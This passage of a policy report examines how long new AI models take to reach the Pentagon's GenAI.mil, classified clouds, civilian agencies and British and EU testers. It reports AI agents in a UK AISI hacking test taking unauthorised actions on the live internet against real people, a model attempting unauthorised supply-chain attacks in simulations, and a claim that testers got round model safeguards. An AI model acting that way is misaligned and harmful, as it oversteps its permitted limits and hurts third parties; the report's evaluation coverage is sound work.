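The department's account of its growth in AI use is also doubtful. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that 1.5 million people were using GenAI.mil and that the department had only 80,000 AI users in December, according to DefenseScoop (2026). But *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that NIPRGPT alone had 700,000 users before the Air Force closed it. NIPRGPT had 80,000 users after its first three months, in 2024, so Michael may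 have been using an old figure. Or he may have counted only regular users in December but everyone who had ever logged in by June. Either way, GenAI.mil probably replaced much of the existing use as well as adding to it.

### When Grok arrived

Reports conflict on when the Pentagon added Grok to GenAI.mil. Breaking Defense wrote in February 2026 that it had done so on 22 December 2025. The Pentagon's announcement that day, *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, describes only an agreement with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and a target of early 2026 for putting Grok on the site. In January Hegseth said that Grok would "go live later this month", according to Air University, the Air Force's education body. In February DefenseScoop still described this as a plan, and on the eve of the August announcements Nextgov wrote that the department had not announced any deployment.

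The official release for Grok says the department launched it "today", meaning 31 August. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Lopez's story for the Pentagon's news service, gives the same date. Breaking Defense seems to have mistaken the agreement for the launch. Grok therefore reached the site 252 days after the agreement was signed. A small trial might have started earlier, though none of these accounts mentions one.

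The release lists features such as three reasoning modes and saved workspaces but not Grok's version number, so outsiders can't tell whether staff got Grok 4.6, which had come out in August, or an older version. It also doesn't mention live access to posts on X, which the December announcement had advertised as a "decisive information advantage".

### The 30-day target

In the Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) says that it "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". Hegseth, who issued the memorandum, ordered the department's chief digital and AI office to set up a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future models.

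He also tried to remove the causes of delay. The memorandum creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. It tells officials to accept one another's authorities to operate, so that a system approved in one part of the department doesn't need a full review in another. It also accepts some danger from the models, on the grounds that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (models not quite doing what their makers intend).

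Google's next major model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, took almost twice the target time to reach GenAI.mil. It came out in February, and Google's Karen Dahut said in late April that GenAI.mil users were getting it "only eight weeks behind all the commercial customers". She meant this as praise, and the wait was shorter than most in government clouds.

The eight weeks may overstate the delay because, according to Nextgov, military users had already had a preview of the model for several weeks. If a preview counts as deployment, the Pentagon could have met the deadline or missed it by only a few days. The memorandum is unclear on this, and on whether "the latest models" means the newest from every supplier or just one good new model.

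Gemini 3 Flash probably took longer, about four months. Google Cloud called it the company's "most recently released" model in a post from around the end of 2025, but the Pentagon didn't list it among the new models for GenAI.mil until 27 April 2026 (Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*).

A later model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, met the target easily. It reached GenAI.mil, at Impact Level 5, on the day of its public release, according to defence and Google leaders quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. One of them called this "unheard of in the national security enterprise". Dahut attributes Google's speed to its shared infrastructure, which means the company doesn't have to install the model a second time. She was promoting Google's cloud when she said this, but a same-day launch fits her explanation. However, Flash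 is Google's faster, cheaper line, and the stronger Pro model took eight weeks.

ChatGPT missed the target by a wide margin. The version that opened on 31 August was "5.4 Terra", according to a person familiar with OpenAI's work cited in DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The source may have confused two names, because Terra is otherwise the middle model of the GPT-5.6 family. If the model was some form of GPT-5.4, the Pentagon was two releases behind, since GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were already out. The same person said that staff would "soon" get GPT-5.6 Terra and called it OpenAI's most advanced model, although OpenAI's flagship was Sol.

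| Model | Public release | On GenAI.mil | Days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | by about the end of 2025 | 27 April 2026 | about 120 | Salcedo |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | late April 2026 | about 56, less if previews count | Nextgov |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | same day | 0 | AFCEA |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 179 | DefenseScoop |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9 July 2026 | not yet on 31 August 2026 | more than 53 | DefenseScoop |

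GPT-5.4 took 179 days partly because the Pentagon first had to build and test an environment for ChatGPT. That setup only had to be done once, so adding a second OpenAI model should be faster. GPT-5.6 Terra will be a better test of the 30-day target than GPT-5.4, though it had already missed the deadline when the site added ChatGPT.

The memorandum sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and its other demands can conflict with meeting it. It also calls for "any lawful use" wording in every AI contract within 180 days and for models free from usage limits that might restrict lawful military work. Officials had planned to add Claude to GenAI.mil along with the others, but they gave it up when Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions. Whenever the maker of a leading model insists on limits, the department has to accept them or go without that model.

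Outsiders have to work out the delays from press reports, but the department should have better figures, because the memorandum makes GenAI.mil one of seven priority projects and requires monthly reports to the deputy secretary on how fast each one is deploying. An adversary would learn very little if the department published the dates for unclassified models.

### Civilian agencies

Civil servants outside the military can get AI tools more cheaply, and sometimes sooner. OpenAI offered ChatGPT at a significant discount in August 2025 through GSA's OneGov scheme, according to Nextgov. Agencies had been using it since at least January 2025.

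The discount removes price as an obstacle, but each agency still has to authorise the product for its own data. According to one unnamed source, staff at the Department of Health and Human Services had GPT-5.6 within 22 days of its release. This civilian department has no 30-day rule, but it appears to have met the Pentagon's 30-day target for the model when the Pentagon did not.

The comparison is a little unfair to the Pentagon, because GenAI.mil needs Impact Level 5 authorisation, which is stricter than the Moderate authorisation ChatGPT Enterprise has. A logistics officer listing which units are short of spare parts is handling more sensitive information than a health official drafting a public notice.

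Civil servants also don't all get the same models. If Azure Government still had nothing newer than GPT-5.1 in late July, staff whose agency ran its own chatbot there were four or five OpenAI releases behind colleagues at Health and Human Services. Access to Google's models was more even, since Google said in April that it would give Gemini 3.1 Pro to civilian users of Gemini for Government as well as to the military.

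GSA's other service, USAi, lets agencies try models from several companies before they choose one. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) says it launched in August 2025, costs nothing up front, and lets staff compare tools side by side without exposing sensitive data. GSA promises "the latest AI models" but names none, so readers can't check how recent they are. An agency that likes a model still has to buy and approve it, so an official could test a new model on USAi while doing casework with an older one.

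### Does office work need the newest model?

Defenders of slower approval argue that most government work doesn't need a frontier model. A person familiar with the military's use of OpenAI's products told Fortune that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, routine and document-heavy, in fields such as personnel, logistics and contracting. The source had an interest in making ChatGPT sound useful for this work, but the description is plausible, and a six-month-old model can summarise a contract.

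The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete order for a military exercise in six weeks with nine writers, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months, according to congressional testimony reported by Military Times (2026). The department testified in May, before the site had ChatGPT or Grok. In another of the military's examples, a user at Navy Recruiting Command built a database in three months instead of several years.

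The quality of an agency's own documents may matter more than which model it uses. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes how the Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, searches a library of approved guidance to tell recruiters which waiver an applicant needs. If the rule it finds is out of date, a stronger model will still give recruiters the wrong rule.

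All these examples come from the military itself, and they compare using AI with not using it. To support the defenders' argument, they would have to compare an old model with a new one.

The argument is weakest for agents, which carry out a series of steps without waiting for a person at each one, so small differences in reliability add up. If a task has ten steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish about 60% of such tasks, and one that is right 99% of the time would finish about 90%. Military users had built more than 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April, and the department later counted hundreds of thousands. An officer would probably notice a better model in an agent that reconciles supply records overnight, but would barely notice it in a rewritten memo.

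Newer models also help more with computer security than with letter writing. The Pentagon's AI task force built an agent that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to the task force's leader. It built the agent in a tent with the soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division who did the work, so their knowledge may explain much of the saving. But models have been improving quickly at hacking, and defenders using last year's model may face attackers using one released this month.

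Staff complain mostly about things other than which model they have. *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, from the technology news site BGR, reports that some service members said GenAI.mil resembled a commercial product more than a "military force multiplier". Others worried about errors and about the stored Google search results that the system uses by default. The official who told Vincent how much faster Claude was at home also blamed missing tools more than the models.

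That official complained that staff couldn't build agents, but the site had offered a tool for building them, Agent Designer, since the spring. The official may not have known about it, or may have wanted agents that could act in other systems, such as email. Official counts of agents can't show whether the people who need agents have found them.

ChatGPT's arrival did not fix this. It launched with chat, file uploads, project folders and custom versions of the chatbot, and the department said other features would follow "over time". Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 would improve the answers, but it would not connect the chatbot to staff email. A staff member in a hurry may still prefer a personal account at home, which has both the newest model and better tools, even though controlled information is not supposed to go there.

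## How old are the models on classified networks?

In January 2026, Microsoft added OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to its clouds for Secret and Top Secret work, 35 days after the model's public release. That is the shortest delay for any model whose arrival date on a classified network is public. Microsoft has not announced a newer model for those clouds. At the end of November 2026, an intelligence analyst using OpenAI's models there may have had one almost a year old, or a much newer one that Microsoft had installed without announcing it.

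### Getting a model across an air gap

When a company updates a model on its ordinary servers, customers get the new version with their next request, but on an air-gapped network somebody has to bring the new version inside.

Before a model can run on a classified network, its developer has to agree and to trust whoever will keep the copy of the weights. In the best-documented cases that was Microsoft or Amazon, which already ran classified clouds. Staff then have to check the files and transfer them to the network, along with the software that runs the model.

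An air-gapped cloud needs its own chips for a new model because it can't borrow spare capacity from data centres elsewhere. Microsoft spent 18 months on its first system of this kind, including overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa, according to McKay's *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies*. On 4 December 2025, Microsoft added Nvidia's H200 chips to its Secret and Top Secret clouds, according to its *Azure Government* blog. GPT-5.2 arrived six weeks later. Microsoft didn't say that the model needed the new chips, but the order of events suggests that hardware can delay a model's arrival.

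Security officials also have to accredit each classified cloud separately. The Secret cloud has an Impact Level 6 authorisation from the Defense Information Systems Agency, according to Microsoft. The Top Secret cloud is authorised under Intelligence Community Directive 503, the spy agencies' rules for accepting the risks of a computer system. Its buildings follow another directive on secure facilities. Approval for unclassified work does not carry over to classified work. Breaking Defense described clearance for secret and top secret data as "a much higher hurdle" than the one models must pass for GenAI.mil.

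Much of this work happens only once, because the building, the chips and the authorisation of the service can be reused for the next model. A second model should therefore take much less time than the first. But staff still have to transfer, install and test each new version and the features around it. Amazon launched Bedrock in its Top Secret cloud without two of its main features, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. One lets a model search a customer's documents and the other lets it act as an agent. AWS planned to add both later.

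### What a model loses and gains inside

A model on an air-gapped network can't search the web, so its information ends with its training data unless someone supplies newer documents. An analyst who asks about last week's coup will get a useful answer only if the model has access to the agency's own reports on it. Amazon's Top Secret customers could build a search tool for such documents themselves, since the launch included a model that converts passages of text into numbers so that software can find related ones.

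The developer also can't see how people use its model. OpenAI has no access to prompts and answers in Azure's Top Secret cloud, according to Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025). This protects secrets, but it also prevents OpenAI from detecting misuse or new kinds of mistakes from its own logs. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (January 2026) lists better monitoring and safety guardrails for classified deployments among the company's remaining tasks.

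OpenAI tried to keep more control when it made its own agreement with the Pentagon in late February 2026. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company says that its models will run only in the cloud, not on equipment in the field, that its own safeguards will stay in place, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances will remain "in the loop". Those staff might review what the models do, or they might only maintain the safeguards, and their role matters a good deal to whether the company could detect a breach of its terms.

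Small fixes also take longer to reach classified networks. According to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*, OpenAI found in the spring of 2026 that its models had started to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. The company had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it added an instruction to the model's prompt to suppress these mentions. A developer can make that change on its own servers in minutes. On a classified network, someone with access would have to learn about the problem, bring the fix in and apply it. Fixing a more serious problem, such as a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards, would require the same steps.

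One advantage of slow updates is that a unit that has tested a model can expect it to behave the same way next month. Public users can't always count on that. In August, for example, OpenAI replaced two of its GPT-5.6 models without changing their names.

The main benefit of running a model on a classified network is access to secret data. A January memorandum from the Department of War told every part of the department to hand over catalogues of its data, at all classification levels, within 30 days. A year-old model that can read intelligence reports can answer questions that the best public model can't. Agencies can also customise the models they run on these networks. Microsoft lets customers train its OpenAI models further on their own data. A companion service, authorised for Top Secret use on the same day as the OpenAI service, lets them run open models or build their own. Anthropic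 went further with Claude Gov and changed the model itself.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, told DefenseScoop (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026) that much of the Defense Department's work involves printing briefing papers, filling out rigid forms and formatting talking points. If she is right, an older model would be good enough for a large share of the work on classified networks.

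### The first arrivals

The earliest known case is Microsoft's deployment of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies. Microsoft had installed a GPT-4-based model in a cloud isolated from the internet. Fortune (2024) carried Bloomberg's report of the installation on 7 May 2024, 420 days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the usual figure of a 14-month lag comes from that date. But the installation was for testing, as FedScoop noted the following January. Agencies could not use Microsoft's OpenAI service for real top-secret work until it was authorised, which Microsoft announced on 16 January 2025. The model Microsoft named that day, GPT-4o, was 248 days old.

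Agencies therefore waited more than fourteen months to use an OpenAI model. Microsoft began its 18 months of work around November 2022, before GPT-4 was public, and most of the wait was for a new kind of system that any model would have needed. The fourteen-month gap therefore overstates how hard it is to move a model onto a classified network.

Amazon Bedrock opened in the AWS Top Secret cloud on 13 January 2025 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AWS News Feed's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. AWS's own post specifies the "upgraded" Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on 22 October 2024, so the wait was 83 days. Counting from the first model of that name, which Anthropic released on 20 June, would give 207 days. The upgraded version was still Anthropic's strongest public model when it arrived, so Top Secret users of Bedrock were level with the public until Anthropic released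 Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025.

AWS's Top Secret customers were also ahead of much of the unclassified government, since AWS did not announce approval for even the older version in GovCloud until 130 days after the Top Secret launch. In April 2026, Microsoft's classified customers were ahead of its unclassified government customers too. Customers with more secret data therefore do not always get older models. Intelligence agencies may have pressed harder for new ones, since Microsoft says customer demand sped up the GPT-5.2 release.

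The Defense Information Systems Agency authorised Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service for Secret data in early February 2025, about three weeks after the Top Secret announcement, according to *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 16 April 2025). Phillips did not say which model Secret users had. Amazon's public plans concerned infrastructure more than models. The company intended to open a second cloud region for Secret data by the end of 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AWS GovCloud gets high-level security approvals for Anthropic and Meta AI models* (2025).

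Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud, Google Distributed Cloud, which can run inside a customer's own building. In April 2025, Google announced plans to bring Gemini to this version. It doesn't use the shared infrastructure that let Google put Gemini 3.5 Flash on GenAI.mil the day the public got it, so Google has to install a separate copy of the model, as Microsoft and Amazon do on their air-gapped systems.

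| Model | Network | Date | Days after public release | What the date marks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Azure, air-gapped | 7 May 2024 | 420 | Report of a test deployment | Fortune |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | AWS Top Secret | 13 January 2025 | 83 | Availability | AWS |
| GPT-4o | Azure Top Secret | 16 January 2025 | 248 | Authorisation announced | Microsoft |
| Not named | Azure Secret | Early February 2025 | Unknown | Authorisation | Phillips |
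| GPT-5.2 | Azure Secret and Top Secret | 15 January 2026 | 35 | Availability | Microsoft |

The waits in this table fell sharply, but they are not strictly comparable because the dates mark different events. The table omits the planned installation of o1 at Los Alamos because OpenAI gave no completion date. All five rows give the day a model or service arrived, but an analyst using it later needs to know how long it has been there. GPT-5.2 was 35 days old when it arrived and was OpenAI's newest general model, but it no longer was by early March, when the public got GPT-5.4.

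### The agreements of 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon to put their AI on classified networks, and it added Oracle a few hours later. SpaceX by then included xAI, and Reflection is a newer company backed by Nvidia. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

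Some of the eight companies will mostly host other firms' models or supply the machines, so they will not necessarily add eight new models. Emil Michael said the department had wanted a mixture of open-source developers, proprietary developers and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's models were available on classified networks before the agreements, as Microsoft had offered one for Top Secret work since January 2025. But DefenseScoop reported that, of the four developers the Pentagon first signed for frontier AI, only Anthropic had been part of the department's classified work, with its models supplied through the data company Palantir. A model can evidently be available in an authorised cloud long before the department builds it into its tools. Palantir was also an early customer for OpenAI's models in both of Microsoft's classified clouds, according to Phillips,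 so some officials may have used them without the department counting that use.

It is unclear what changed on 1 May. Breaking Defense described the eight companies' AI as "now approved" for classified networks, but a Pentagon spokesperson told it that some firms were still finalising details. DefenseScoop could not establish which companies already had full authorisation. The official release, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, says that the eight "will provide resources" to deploy their technology, which could describe work that had barely started.

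The release includes no promise about update speed and no model versions. The January memorandum's 30-day target applies to "future model acquisition", according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), so the Pentagon could have written it into the agreements it signed in the spring. MediaPost reports that the full texts of the Google and OpenAI agreements are not public, so outsiders can't check. Microsoft delivered GPT-5.2 quickly but would still have missed a 30-day deadline by five days.

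Tools also have to be switched to a new model after it becomes available. The memorandum requires systems whose components the department can replace "at commercial velocity", and the removal of Claude tested this. According to Michael, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers 195 days after Hegseth ordered the change. A routine update should be faster, because changing versions is easier than changing suppliers and a lawsuit was under way during the removal. But a tool such as Maven may still use an old model for months after a newer one is available in the same cloud.

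Michael's remarks in September about soldiers using ChatGPT and Grok in Maven are the best evidence that models from the new suppliers were running, but he gave no version numbers. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power* notes that Hegseth had announced plans in January to put Grok on both classified and unclassified networks.

Congress says it knows little more than the press. According to a July letter to the Pentagon, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), the department had released no meaningful information about the limits in its AI contracts and had not told Congress or the public how it uses the tools.

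### Which versions are running now?

The most recent independent evidence is Sanfilippo's guide *Azure Government* (2024, updated 9 August 2026), which lists GPT-5.2 as the OpenAI model in the Secret and Top Secret clouds. As of 28 November, Microsoft's blog had no later announcement for either cloud. If GPT-5.2 was still the newest model there then, it was 352 days old, and OpenAI had released at least four newer general models to the public.

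Microsoft doesn't announce every model, so the last one it announced for classified networks may not be the newest one there. The same blog has no post about GPT-5.1 reaching the unclassified government cloud, although Microsoft's own catalogue listed it there by April. Relying on announcements therefore tends to make classified networks look further behind than they are.

Microsoft's announcement of 9 September adds to the uncertainty because it doesn't make clear whether the GPT-5.6 models are available in the classified clouds. Microsoft describes new AI features "across" its US government clouds, which include the classified ones, but says only that the GPT-5.6 models are available in Azure Government, its name for the unclassified cloud. They are probably available only there, since Microsoft named the Secret and Top Secret clouds in the title of its announcement when GPT-5.2 arrived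 in them.

No public catalogue shows how old the models on classified networks are. Microsoft publishes a list of models for unclassified government customers, but on its page *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, it tells customers to ask their account representative which services are available in the Secret cloud. An outsider could easily assume from the missing list that classified clouds have few models. Outsiders also can't see which old models agencies still use, so those networks can look more up to date than they are.

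Announcement dates can make the wait look longer or shorter than it was. Secret users had authorisation for Microsoft's OpenAI service about ten weeks before Phillips announced it, so counting from his post overstates their wait. The May 2024 reports of GPT-4 made the wait look too short, because they described a system that agencies could only test.

Companies also have more reason to publicise quick arrivals than slow ones, so an average of the published waits would probably understate the typical wait, as it would for the unclassified clouds.

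Classified networks may also hold models that no vendor has announced for them. An agency can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines without telling anyone. The NSA has used Mythos, but nobody has said publicly where the model ran. If a copy was on a classified network in April 2026, some NSA staff had a newer model there than any the public could buy, while users of Microsoft's classified clouds may still have had GPT-5.2.

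## Do other governments get models earlier or later than Washington?

Britain's testers have received several American models about as early as officials in Washington, and got at least one before the US agency that defends civilian networks. The European Union spent the spring of 2026 asking for that model, and its cybersecurity agency still had no access on 1 July. Britain and the EU both depend on American companies for these models, and in June and September 2026 the US government restricted what those companies could share abroad.

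### What Britain's testers get

Britain set up UK AISI in 2023. The country has no major AI developer of its own, and the institute gets models before deployment under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute's list of publications shows that it had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024 and agreed that April to share model access with its American counterpart. The list also shows that it signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft in May 2026.

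The government doesn't publish a list of the models the institute has seen. Google DeepMind gave the institute Gemini 3 before release, and in January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked in a written parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. He replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Outsiders therefore know mainly about the tests that the institute or a developer chose to disclose.

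The institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how current its access could be. It had published the results, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by 20 April, less than two weeks after Anthropic announced the model. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't establish that the model could break into a well-protected one.

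Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. With so few attempts, part of that improvement could be luck. The newer version also completed a second simulation, centred on industrial control systems, which no model had solved before. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute was testing a restricted model while Anthropic was still improving it, which is closer access than a single test before launch.

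British testers published that first assessment about seven weeks before CISA, the main American civilian cyber defense agency, got full use of the model. Neither British post gives the date the institute received the model, so it's unclear whether the institute had it before CAISI, which was reportedly testing it by 21 April.

The institute also had early access to Anthropic's next models, Mythos and Fable. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that it was "one of only a handful of organisations" to have them before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She said the government had used what it learned to advise companies and regulators, working with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. One peer claimed that the institute had found ways round the models' safeguards, including some that could yield instructions for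 making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed the testing but didn't address that claim. If the peer was right, officials learned of a problem through early access but had no power to make the company fix it.

Evidence emerged in late July, through an accident, that British access had survived the American restrictions of June. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two while running without its cyber filters, which few customers could have done. According to OpenAI, the testers had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but had not explicitly told them what they could and could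 not do with it. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

### Britain loses a model and gets its place back

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, which did not include UK AISI. It was the first time the institute had not received an Anthropic model before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

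By contrast, the institute did have access to OpenAI's flagship that week. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. OpenAI (2026) describes Astra, its first model at the Critical level for hacking, as the most capable it has broadly deployed. So a model's danger alone does not explain Britain's exclusion. On 28 September the institute reported that Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

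De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, in a story NDTV Profit published as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Both accounts can be accurate, since Anthropic could have said who had the model without explaining why others didn't.

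A possible reason emerged later that month. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relayed a senior official's explanation that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

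The official's description is hard to reconcile with Britain's testing of Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Astra before their releases. American officials may have tested each model first, with the British second but still ahead of the public, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested. Mint wrote that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request, but the reports don't establish whether the request or Anthropic's own judgement kept Mythos 5.1 from Britain.

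The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had already reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google had announced Argon on 30 September, as 9to5Google reported, so that test alone doesn't prove Britain saw the model before its announcement. Narayan had lobbied for the change and said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped the talks.

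None of these reports specifies whether British testers now get a model at the same time as CAISI or later. When asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

British civil servants gain little directly from any of this. Narayan said that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and that officials were trying to patch them faster. He didn't name the models, so it's unclear from his announcement whether the pilots used any that the public lacked. The pilots were also security projects, like CISA's work with Mythos Preview, so they don't show how old the chatbots are that British caseworkers use to draft letters.

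### The European Union asks for Mythos

Unlike UK AISI, the EU has a legal power to demand access to models. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and require the developer to provide access, including to source code. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. They do not oblige a developer to hand over a model before its release, and the Act applies to models placed on the EU market. A company that offered a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, could presumably argue that the Act did not apply.

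None of those powers was in force when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. The Commission tried for weeks to get the model without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded that once the Act's powers started in August, the Commission would make sure to receive access "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

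Anthropic may not have been free to give the EU access to Mythos. US officials had recently blocked a wider distribution of the model on security grounds, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. As Commission officials prepared to visit San Francisco in May, a person familiar with the matter said that giving the EU access would probably need US government approval, according to Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*.

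In May, OpenAI was sharing GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its then-current model, with the Commission's AI Office and with European governments and businesses, while another American developer turned the EU away. The two companies had the same home government, so the difference came from the companies, the models or how officials in Washington felt about each.

At the end of May Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos Preview. That would make ENISA the first EU body with the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The American export controls came less than two weeks later. On 1 July, 85 days after Anthropic announced the model, the Commission confirmed that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify'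 Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). By then UK AISI had tested two versions of Mythos Preview and its successor.

### What the June directive did to allies

On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's statement in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. As Anthropic described it, the directive made no exception for allies, so it applied to British government scientists as well as customers in hostile countries. Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

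At first the directive delayed foreign governments no more than American ones, because Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time and switched both models off for everybody. One peer made this point in the Lords in defence of the Americans, adding that he saw no hidden agenda. Foreign governments fell behind two weeks later, on 26 June, when Mythos 5 came back for more than 100 approved American organisations and agencies but not for allied governments, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

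Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* gives 30 June as the end of the controls. Slaughter and May gives the same date but adds that limits on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States. The institute tested Mythos 5 in late July, so at least one foreign government body was using it within a month of that date, either under an exception or because the remaining limits didn't cover evaluators.

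The restrictions raised concerns among allies about their dependence on American AI. In July the House of Commons science committee said the restrictions showed that even an ally's decisions could cut Britain off from critical technologies, MLex reported. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* calls the suspension the first real use of a "kill switch" that Europeans had long feared, though it thinks a similar cut-off of ordinary office software or cloud hosting is unlikely to be widespread or long. On 14 July, members of the European Parliament questioned an Anthropic employee about Europe's reliance on American AI, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

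The British government responded by pointing to £1.6 billion for domestic AI, including £1.1 billion for hardware. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, wanted a national model and said it would cost "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". A model built on that budget would probably not match Mythos at finding software flaws, but no foreign government could switch it off.

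The directive also exposed a conflict that the EU's new powers could make worse. If Commerce issued a similar order today, the Commission could demand access to a model that American law forbade the developer to show it. The company's simplest option would be to keep the model off the European market.

The United States has a reasonable case for going first, because its networks are an obvious target, the models come from US companies, and every extra copy or account is another way for a model to leak. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes doesn't prepare the United States for a shared crisis, such as a financial crash, and weakens the evidence everyone needs. The British results give this some support, since the institute published detailed findings on Mythos Preview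 that American companies could read, whereas CAISI had stopped publishing by the autumn.

The rules for the next model are unknown because the framework that implements the June executive order is still secret. Conner lists as an open question whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, October's reversal was an exception for Britain, and if it doesn't, the September request was a separate decision that officials could repeat at any time. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that groups on the left and the right had jointly asked the administration to publish the framework.

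### Australia and China

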